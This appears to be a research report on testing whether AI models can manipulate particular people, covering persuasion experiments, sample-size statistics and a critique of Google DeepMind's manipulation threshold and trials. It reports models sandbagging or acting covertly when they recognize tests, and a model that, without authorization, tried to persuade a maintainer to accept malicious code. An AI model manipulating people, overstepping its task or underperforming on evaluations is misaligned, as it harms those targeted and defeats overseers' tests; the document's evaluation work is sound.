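The closest experiment on biased AI advice tested members of the public, not officials. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final one. The researchers had secretly given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative slant.

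Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Both groups moved about 8% of the budget against their own party's usual priorities, after as few as three messages to GPT-3.5, a model now far out of date.

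People who noticed the slant were influenced no less than people who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it casts doubt on the idea that being alert to bias would protect an official. In another part of the experiment, about unfamiliar political topics, four in five opening questions simply asked what the topic was. The chatbots could influence those participants through what they included in their explanations, so this part comes closer than most persuasion experiments to testing the effect of control over information.

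A pretend mayor has no voters or finance department and loses nothing by changing a budget, so real mayors would probably change their budgets less. Research on AI advisers for actual politicians has mostly examined the advice. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), for example, compares the reasoning of six models with the reasons Romanian legislators gave for their bills. This comparison can reveal a slant in the models' reasoning, but not whether that slant would change a legislator's vote.

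### Leaders who consult chatbots

Senior politicians already use these systems. According to Thanh Danh (2025) in *AI in government?*, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT "quite often" for a second opinion. One question he mentioned asking was whether the government should think the complete opposite, which at least invites disagreement. Han (2026) reports in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* that the American senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as public health insurance.

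Staff use chatbots too. In November 2026 the British government said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of a speech by the prime minister, but that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

The most consequential case is Donald Trump's use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME report that Trump spent hours asking Grok questions in December 2025. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and an official who was there said Grok predicted that many would celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month.

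The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that a chatbot started a military operation. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok. The aftermath may matter more for capture. People did celebrate, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. An official is likely to give an adviser's next recommendation more weight if the adviser has been right about something important.

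House Judiciary Democrats object that Grok's owner has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro, and that a chatbot's designers can alter its answers to suit themselves. They are Trump's political opponents, and their examples concern other changes to Grok, such as one in July 2025 after which it praised Hitler. Still, a leader who relies on one company's chatbot gives whoever controls it a possible way to influence that leader.

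In October 2026, South Korean president Lee Jae Myung defended a decision to let the heads of two investigation and prosecution agencies attend cabinet meetings by posting a supporting answer from Google's Gemini. His office said he already held this view and had stated it publicly on 13 October (Park, 2026, *Blue House: President is not leaning on AI to govern*). If so, he used Gemini to justify his view, and it did not change his mind.

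*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians responded with Gemini answers that they said supported their own side. When the newspaper Chosun Ilbo asked Gemini whether the practice was right, it answered that such officials did not normally attend (ifeng's *On affairs of state, Lee Jae Myung: I asked AI* (2026)). A model whose answers vary this much with the question isn't pushing everyone towards one position, but it could tip a close decision if a hesitant official asks a leading question and takes the reply as independent confirmation.

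### Whether officials are harder to persuade

Officials probably resist persuasion better than volunteers, because they have staff who check claims, opponents who look for mistakes, and long experience of lobbyists. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, policy professionals changed their views about half as much as people recruited online. Bryson argues that the more powerful a person is, the more they need a network that holds them to account.

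But a persuader can also put far more effort into an official than into a volunteer. There are few ministers, their speeches and interviews are public, and one decision may be worth enough to justify months of preparation. Ministers are short of time, which is partly why an AI adviser appeals to them. Their experience with lobbyists may not protect them much, because a lobbyist has a known client, while an AI assistant can seem neutral.

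Officials seem to be protected mainly by the people around them. Other officials stopped the interception of the Chinese ship, and Vivalt and Coville's results give little reason to think that policymakers are individually less prone to bias. A leader loses much of that protection if they consult a chatbot alone, or if their staff all check its answers with the same chatbot. An inability argument therefore can't assume that every official has this protection.

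No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned serving ministers, judges or regulators to a persuasive AI and measured their decisions. Hjort and colleagues studied real mayors and real policies, but the mayors heard honest evidence from human presenters. Fisher and colleagues tested biased AI on people who were only playing the role of mayor. Nobody has measured how months of relying on a slanted adviser would affect either group. For senior decision-makers at AI companies, we have only the expert guesses that Levy and colleagues collected.

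Records of officials' conversations could fill part of this gap. House Judiciary Democrats argue that American law already requires the White House to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots. Like attackers' chatbot logs, these records could show who first suggested an option, but not what the president would have decided without the chatbot.

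## Testing whether a model can sway a particular person

Nobody seems to have counted how often an AI system gets a serving official to change a decision or an employee to leak a secret. In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues noted the same gap for models that try to get people to disable oversight or hand over sensitive data. A developer arguing that its model can't do these things needs a trial that counts how often the model succeeds, because an average shift in opinion can hide the few people whose views change a lot.

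### Designing the trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could talk one of its employees into leaking a file. Researchers first define success as an action, such as sending a particular document to an outside address against company rules. The document is a decoy, but the employee doesn't know that and so faces much the same choice as a real insider. Asking employees how willing they would be to send it is a poor substitute. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

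Participants should resemble the people a real persuader would approach, such as employees with similar access and training for the leak, or other mayors for a mayor's decision. Participants also shouldn't expect anyone to try to persuade them. Gressel and colleagues, who ran the week-long messaging experiment, told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Afterwards, they revealed the deception and offered to delete the data.

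Contact should last as long as it would in a real campaign. Gressel and colleagues asked for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for seven days, which is long for an experiment but short compared with the months or years that spy recruiters take. The whole campaign against one person counts as one trial, however many messages the model sends, because conversations with the same person aren't independent.

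At the end, the researchers count the people who took the action. Even without a control group, this count sets an upper limit on the model's success rate, because it includes everyone the model persuaded. A control group becomes useful if several people act, because some might have done so anyway.

### How many people the trial needs

When nobody in a trial gives way, the rule of three provides the 95% upper confidence limit on p. For 99% confidence, the chance of no successes, (1 − p)^n, has to fall to 1% instead of 5%. Solving for n, the number of people, gives

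n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

If a model fails with every person tested, it takes about 4.6/p people to show with 99% confidence that its success rate is below a small value p, compared with 3/p at 95% confidence. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest requiring 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% on each task, which means the model has to fail with 4,603 people in a row on each one.

That rule would reject many models whose true success rate is well below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would succeed with at least one of 4,603 people 37% of the time. A larger trial can allow a few successes and give the same confidence.

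| Successes allowed | People needed for 99% confidence that p is below 0.1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 63% |
| 1 | About 6,640 | 86% |
| 2 | About 8,410 | 95% |
| 3 | About 10,050 | 98% |

The developer has to choose a row before the trial starts. Otherwise it could keep adding people until a run of lucky results brought the model under the limit.

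The standard applies to each task, so these errors add up. On ten tasks, the model with a true rate of 0.01% would pass all ten of the smallest trials about 1% of the time. It would pass all ten of the largest about 82% of the time, but those ten trials would need roughly 100,000 participants in total.

A single trial is affordable. Paying 4,603 volunteers about £12 an hour to spend 15 minutes a day with the model for a week would cost roughly £97,000. It would be much harder to find 4,603 people who have access to real secrets and whose employers would let researchers deceive them.

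Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer people. In Gressel and colleagues' study, 10 of 22 participants installed an app when the AI asked them to. With a sample this small, the true rate could be between about 24% and 68%, but even 24% is too high to argue that the model is unable to get people to install an app.

### Whether the limit is low enough

Whether a limit on p is low enough depends on N, the number of people the persuader can approach. The chance of at least one success can't exceed Np. This holds even if some people are easier to persuade than others, or if they influence one another, as long as the participants were a fair sample of the real targets. A model that barely met the 0.1% standard could therefore have up to a 20% chance of recruiting at least one of 200 employees.

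To keep that chance below 1%, p has to be below 0.01/N. Showing this at 95% confidence requires a trial with no successes among about 300 people for every person in the target pool, or about 460 at 99% confidence.

| Threat | People approached (N) | Highest acceptable p | People needed, 95% confidence | People needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 1 | 1% | 300 | 460 |
| Insider, small team | 20 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,200 |
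| Insider, larger company | 200 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 92,000 |
| Lone attacker among a chatbot's users | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 460 billion |

The trial for 200 employees would need about as many participants as two years of research by the Human Influence team at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. The team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). If the company relies on employees to report one approach in five, the limit rises to one in 500 and the trial needs only 1,500 people. However, the developer is then arguing that its safeguards work.

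The trial for one official needs the fewest people, but they are the hardest to recruit. It may be possible with mayors, since Hjort and colleagues got 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to join one of their experiments in Brazil. Fewer than 300 serving defence ministers would agree to take part.

Even with suitable participants, the limit applies to an official picked at random, not to the one the persuader wants. Suppose one mayor in 1,000 would certainly give way and the others never would. A trial with 300 mayors would have a 74% chance of finding no successes. If the decision belonged to the susceptible mayor, the persuader would succeed every time. A developer can therefore say that a typical official would resist its model, but it needs information about a particular official to say more about that person.

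### Comparing the model with skilled people

Skilled people already recruit spies and win over officials, so, as with fraud, evaluators can't rule out that a model equally good at persuasion could do the same. Performing worse than these people doesn't rule out the threat either, because a model half as good as an experienced recruiter may still succeed often enough to cause harm.

Hackenburg and colleagues first released the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders in June 2026. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. Three of the experiments used the standard design to measure opinions on British policies, with either an AI or a person as the persuader. Nobody told participants which they were talking to.

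The researchers took several steps to help the human side. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the best performers won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
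|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with the AI as a model | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

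The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A recruiter who approaches an engineer on LinkedIn can't answer every reply with 300 words one second later without arousing suspicion. A test of that threat should therefore use messages of normal length and speed. The slower AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, so this restriction doesn't support an argument that the model is unable to carry out the threat.

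The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The AI also raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points. This share is closer than the average gift to what an any-few threat requires.

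Linch objects that the study overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict real donations well. The objection is fair, and applies even more strongly to decisions about leaking secrets. The conversations were also short, with a median of 14 minutes in the opinion experiments and 10 in the donation experiment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

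The study also can't show how often a model could recruit an insider, since it tested no comparable action.

Researchers can also check a trial by having skilled people attempt the same task as the model. If experienced recruiters all fail too, although recruiters do succeed in real life, the trial is probably too hard or too small to detect the threat, and the model's failure is weak evidence that it is safe.

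### Simulated people

Because these trials are slow and expensive, a developer may prefer to test its model on another model that plays the target. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. In its experiment, OpenAI's o3 had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal, without being told what the target knew or wanted.

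o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, against a bot programmed to respond only to relevant facts. It succeeded in 51% of 43 games against people who played the same role, and in 43% of 23 games against people acting on their own preferences. These samples are small, and the researchers excluded many other games because the person's first choice didn't fit their assigned or stated values. The gap between the bot and people is still large. People often volunteered information that the bot gave only when asked.

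Language models simulate targets more naturally than that bot, but not always more accurately. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people report their beliefs after every message. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly reverted. A judge model scored how human each target seemed, out of 100. Ordinary language models scored about 65, real people scored 80, and a simulator that explicitly tracked a set of related beliefs scored 81. The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best.

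Other comparisons of simulated and real users are mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users pushed back after 20.5% of an assistant's challenges to their position and 8.2% of its endorsements. One simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, though three others came close to real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users underestimated how often AI agents completed the hardest tasks. The same error in a persuasion test would make a persuader look safer than it is. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), however, the same persuader got similar scores with real participants and with simulated targets given their profiles, although a judge model assigned those scores.

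Even a simulator that matched people's average response perfectly might not reproduce the one person in 1,000 who is persuaded. A million simulated conversations without a success would show that the model almost never persuades the simulator. The same conclusion would apply to people only if the simulator reproduced their rarest responses accurately, and checking this would take thousands of real people. Simulated targets are more useful for finding the model's best tactics before the real trial.

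### Harmless actions and component skills

Tests can safely involve real people if the action is harmless, like installing an ordinary app. But current models already get people to take such easy steps, so these tests can no longer support an argument that a model is unable to sway someone. The decoy file test is more informative because the employee believes that the act is forbidden and risky.

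Failure at one kind of manipulation is also weak evidence of failure at another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, including bargaining, sales and debate. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debate did so least in sales. Zaman and colleagues measured how readily models manipulated, mostly in simulations without human targets, so ability might carry over between tasks better than readiness does. A developer would have to show that it does before using results from one task to draw conclusions about others.

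Developers can also test the skills that manipulation supposedly requires, which Dassanayake and colleagues list as awareness of the situation, strategic planning and theory of mind (a grasp of what others believe and want). But o3 failed a test of planning with theory of mind when it scored 6% against the bot, and it still persuaded about half of the people it talked to, apparently by giving them a lot of information. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people effectively without this skill, so a low score on such a test can't show that a model is unable to persuade.

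### Weak attempts and refusals

A model may also fail because the researchers didn't draw out its full ability, a process developers call elicitation. For manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a version of the model without safety training, training it further to manipulate, or finding prompts that get around its refusals.

The choice of prompt alone can considerably change how persuasive a model is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition experiment, prompting the model to use the strategy that works best on attitudes raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let it combine that strategy with six others raised signing by 23.7 points. A developer that tested only the first prompt would have underestimated the larger effect by almost a third.

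The software around the model matters too. Gressel and colleagues' system added delays and small typing errors, because instant, perfectly written replies would have shown volunteers that they were talking to a chatbot. It also kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. A developer that tested its model without such software might wrongly conclude that the model can't keep up a friendship for a week.

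Linch gives a possible example of weak elicitation. OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used it on the Reddit forum where the human arguments came from, and it reached the 98th percentile of real users. Their accounts had invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. The two figures measure different things, so the gap may have little to do with elicitation. But a criminal would use the lies that an ethics board forbids, so a trial without them may underestimate the danger.

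If researchers count every conversation, they can mistake refusals for failed attempts at persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused most instructions to promote a theory. If a model refused four times in five in a trial with 4,603 people, it would have tried to persuade only about 920. If none of those attempts succeeded, the 99% upper limit on its success rate would be about 0.5%, five times the limit the trial was meant to establish. Researchers should count only the conversations in which the model tried to persuade, or remove its tendency to refuse before the trial.

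### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that recognition can distort results in either direction, because a model might also behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation, and less often when researchers added reasoning about being tested.

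More realistic tests help keep a model's test awareness close to its level in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. In simulations of ordinary use, all three were within 2.6 times their level in real use, much closer than in most handcrafted tests. A trial with real people has some of the same advantage because their messages are genuine.

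But the task itself can reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks worth testing arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect a test no matter how realistic the setting is. An instruction to recruit a spy is likely to raise that suspicion. Researchers could split the job into innocent-looking parts, such as befriending someone and later asking for a file, but this might also stop the model from planning the whole campaign.

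To check for sandbagging, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest varying the setting and the signs of monitoring, and looking for sudden improvements. They also suggest adding random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse, while one that is holding back may improve at first because the noise disrupts its restraint. None of these checks can reliably rule sandbagging out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

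### People researchers can't test

The people most likely to be persuaded are often those whom researchers have the strongest duty to protect. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, had staff review the conversations twice a day and set rules for stopping. These precautions are sensible, but the screening excludes the people a scammer or an extremist recruiter would look for.

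Suppose one target in 100 is in severe distress and has a 20% chance of being persuaded, while the others have no chance. The overall success rate is then 0.2%. If researchers screen out everyone in distress, they will see no successes among 4,603 people and report a rate below 0.1%, an upper limit that is half the true rate.

If researchers know nothing about the people they exclude, they must allow that all of those people might be persuaded. The upper limit for the whole population is then roughly the limit from the trial plus the excluded share. For example, if the trial gives a limit of 0.1% and 1% of people were excluded, the limit for the population is about 1.1%.

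Dropouts cause the same problem, and long trials have many of them. Of the 32 people who enrolled in Gressel and colleagues' main study, 10 withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording whether each person who enrolled took the action, including those who stopped replying. They can't do this for people they never enrolled, so evidence about the most vulnerable has to come from real use, such as chat logs and case reviews.

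## Checking developers' published claims against the threats

Chat logs and case reviews come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model, so the developer has to rely on trials with paid participants. It may publish the results with a judgment on whether the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind did this in November 2025, when it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. A reviewer needs to know what that threshold covers before asking whether the trial could show that a model falls below it.

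### What Google DeepMind's threshold covers

Flynn, King and Dragan announced the threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said the company had developed new tests with human participants.

The current wording is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra precautions. The threshold is a "critical capability level", the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches it if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without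 generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

The company considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no threshold, reasoning that such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This is an inability argument. But the company requires a safety case only for models that reach a critical level, so it doesn't have to set out the inability argument for other models in the same detail.

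The definition doesn't specify how many people must be persuaded. "Systematically" suggests repeated success, and "severe scale" suggests many victims, but one person's decision can harm many people. Even a 1% chance of persuading one official to do something catastrophic could count as expected harm. A reviewer should ask the company how many successes (K) each scenario it considered would require.

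In its reasoning about security, the company seems to have had mainly threats that need a mass opinion shift in mind. It recommends against very costly protection for the weights of a model at this level, partly because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. That is reasonable for elections, where rivals can respond, but not for a conversation with one official, because nobody else may know it is happening.

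Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, but none of them covers manipulation. A model that persuades one user to carry out an attack, or defrauds a few thousand pensioners, would reach a threshold only if the company counted those harms as severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the company for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, even for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

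The definition doesn't put a number on "substantially" either. Read literally, it requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour. The petition experiments suggest that a model can change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs much, so a reviewer should ask whether a change in behaviour alone would count.

The framework doesn't list the "identified" contexts. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes experiments on finance and health and says that the company tests dangerous topics such as terrorism separately. The definition covers only interactions with the model, so it seems to exclude a deepfake of a finance director or a slanted briefing that somebody else passes to a minister.

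The threshold also applies only to misuse by people. In the summer of 2026, a model that AISI was testing on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without authorization, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Google DeepMind covers models that act for themselves separately, with a threshold based on whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight. A model could fall below that threshold and still be good at persuading an engineer.

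### The Gemini 3 Pro trial

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 British participants recruited through Prolific. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that was told to argue for a set position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their opinion before and afterwards, and the researchers also recorded whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

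The company compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. If 50 of 100 people sign a petition after talking to the model, the odds are 50/50, or 1. If 40 of 100 sign after reading the cards, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and the odds ratio is 1/0.67, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

A reviewer needs the underlying shares to estimate p, because an odds ratio doesn't measure how common the outcome is. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 50% to 67%, or from one person in a million to two in a million.

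Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures, and the trial found no significant difference between the two models. The results weren't close to the company's alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level, so the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level. The text doesn't include the odds ratio that would have triggered the alert, which makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

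The lack of a difference between the models is weak evidence of safety. If about half of people show an outcome, a comparison of two groups of 421 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 10 percentage points or more. The groups may also have been smaller. The company gives 610 as the total number of participants but lists groups of 421 and 189 for each model. If the 421 were split between the two models, only about 210 people talked to each. Matching an earlier model is reassuring only if someone has shown that the earlier model was safe.

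Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards, so it didn't fail this proxy test. The company is in effect arguing that the margin was too small to matter. To support that argument, the company needs to state how the size of the effect relates to the harm.

Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This is evidence about the model's safeguards rather than its ability to persuade, and it may not hold for later models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse.

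### What the trial supports for each threat

Even if none of the 421 people who talked to the model had made a large change, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper limit on the rate of large changes at about 0.7%.

| Threat | What a rate of 0.7% would allow |
|---|---|
| One official who responds like the volunteers | A 0.7% chance of success |
| Insider in a team of 20 | A 13% chance of at least one success |
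| Insider among 200 employees | A 76% chance of at least one success |
| Bulk scam costing $1 per conversation and taking $2,000 per victim | 14 times the success rate at which the scam breaks even |
| Lone attacker among a billion users | Seven million people |

The trial is therefore far too small to set a useful upper limit on the risk of insider recruitment, bulk fraud or radicalization. The figure for one official is lower, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that an official deciding a real case would respond like a volunteer answering a survey.

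An average effect is the right evidence for assessing election manipulation, but the trial's estimate is imprecise. For a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people show, groups of 421 and 189 give a margin of error of about 8.6 percentage points on the difference between them. In the earlier example of an election decided by half a point, someone who controlled a widely used assistant needed a net shift of only 0.83 points, well within that margin. An outside campaign would probably still fail, but mainly because few voters would answer its messages, and the trial didn't measure response rates.

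Google DeepMind's verdict could still be right. Persuading someone to leak a secret is much harder than changing a survey answer, so p for a leak is probably far below 0.7%. But this is a judgement about the task's difficulty, which the company would have reached without the trial.

### The study of 10,101 people

The fuller study by Akbulut and colleagues, released in March 2026, describes the method behind the Gemini 3 Pro results and extends it to finance, health and two more countries. Participants took one of two actions that cost them nothing, signing a petition or asking to consult an adviser. They could also give up or stake part of a small bonus. The table compares people who read cards with people who talked to a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics. The shares come from the study's counts, and the figures in brackets are its odds ratios.

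| Outcome | Public policy: AI, cards | Finance: AI, cards | Health: AI, cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 49%, 31% (2.10) | 65%, 35% (3.44) | 55%, 46% (1.42) |
| Strengthened an existing view | 56%, 47% (1.46) | 49%, 17% (4.76) | 59%, 58% (1.04) |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 40%, 34% (1.34) | 20%, 17% (1.20) | 21%, 20% (1.07) |
| Gave up or staked money | 15%, 12% (1.25) | 62%, 52% (1.52) | 11%, 10% (1.16) |

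The model changed people's beliefs most on financial topics, and people who talked to it were about 10 points more likely to stake their bonus. This counts against arguing that the model is incapable of investment fraud, although the sums were tiny. The other financial action, asking to see a professional adviser, is a poor measure of harm because an honest adviser might stop a victim from investing in a scam.

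The health results show why the comparison group matters. Akbulut and colleagues also tested a model that was given a position to argue for but not told to use manipulative tactics. In health, its odds ratio for changing people's minds was 0.79 relative to a few cards, which makes the model look less persuasive than the cards. Yet 41% of the people who had preferred the other supplement changed sides after talking to the model. The cards were written as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. Some people would also have changed their minds without any persuasion, but the study had no group that could show how many.

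Safety training, rather than inability, may explain the weak results in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to its instructions and become less engaging. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other two domains.

None of the four outcomes identifies people whose views moved very far. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as changing sides. Strengthening a view meant moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, which is at most 25 points for someone who starts at or beyond the midpoint. A person who moved by 50 points would count the same as one who barely qualified. Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy theories is more useful to a reviewer because it reports how many people moved by at least 40 points.

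### Why counting tactics doesn't predict success

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only a position to argue for. But the share of people who changed sides did not differ significantly (49% and 46%). Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no detectable gain in persuasion.

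One reason may be that a total count combines tactics that work differently. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which the model blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may turn to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective even if it helped. Most of the persuasion may also have come from ordinary facts and arguments, which the model could use under either set of instructions.

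Manipulative tactics are difficult to count too. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to identify them. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with people only 57% of the time on harder ones. When an AI also played the participant, the share of responses with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5%, so simulated conversations are also a poor way to measure how often a model uses these tactics with people.

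Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from one country may not apply in another. Results from India differed significantly from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views on policy and health but more likely to act on them. The Gemini 3 Pro trial used only British participants, although people use the model in many countries.

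For ethical reasons, the researchers also couldn't instruct the model to be as manipulative with real participants as with simulated ones. King cautions that the laboratory results don't necessarily predict real-world behaviour, and says the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

### Newer models and other rules

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Its table of contents lists a check for deliberate underperformance by the model in the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none in the section on manipulation. It also lists tests of safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, but none against manipulation. A reviewer should ask about both omissions. If a developer has no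 evidence that its safeguards stop manipulation, its case for releasing the model depends entirely on the model being unable to manipulate people.

New models also appear quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, already lists another model, Gemini 4 Neon, dated 18 November. Google DeepMind's framework allows a new version of a model to skip a full assessment if its abilities haven't increased materially, so a reviewer should check which version the participants talked to.

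The European Union's Code of Practice refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, two kinds of target that Google DeepMind's definition doesn't mention. The EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That wording doesn't depend on the number of people affected, so it fits the case of a lonely teenager better than the Code does.

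A developer could therefore conclude that its model is below Google DeepMind's threshold and still not know whether the model creates a risk under EU rules. According to the GovAI review, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate framework to meet their legal obligations in the EU and under California's SB-53. A reviewer of either company's claims should read both of its frameworks, because they may define a risk differently.

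The GovAI review also criticises Google DeepMind for relying on its own judgement and not saying when outside experts will take part or what they will see. This matters more for manipulation than for cyberattacks, because how much persuasion is too much depends on a threat model that only the company has seen. In a cyberattack test, an outsider can at least see whether the model broke into the test network.

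### Questions for a reviewer

1. Whom does the persuader have to move, and how many of them? If a claim mentions only "fraud" or "election interference", ask the developer to split it into separate threats.
2. Did participants do what the threat requires, or something easier? If they did something easier and the model succeeded, the result can't support an inability argument.
3. What did the comparison group do? Ask for the share of people in each group who showed the outcome, and for a group that nobody tried to persuade.
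4. How many people moved a long way? Ask for the full set of individual changes, including those in the comparison group.
5. What is the highest success rate consistent with the data, and how many attempts could a real persuader make? A developer that gives only one of these numbers hasn't limited the risk.
6. Who was missing? Look for people the researchers screened out, people who dropped out, and countries where they ran no trial.
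7. How hard did the developer try to make the model succeed? Ask whether it removed refusals, trained the model for the task and checked for deliberate underperformance.
8. What result would have changed the verdict? The developer should have written down a number before the trial.
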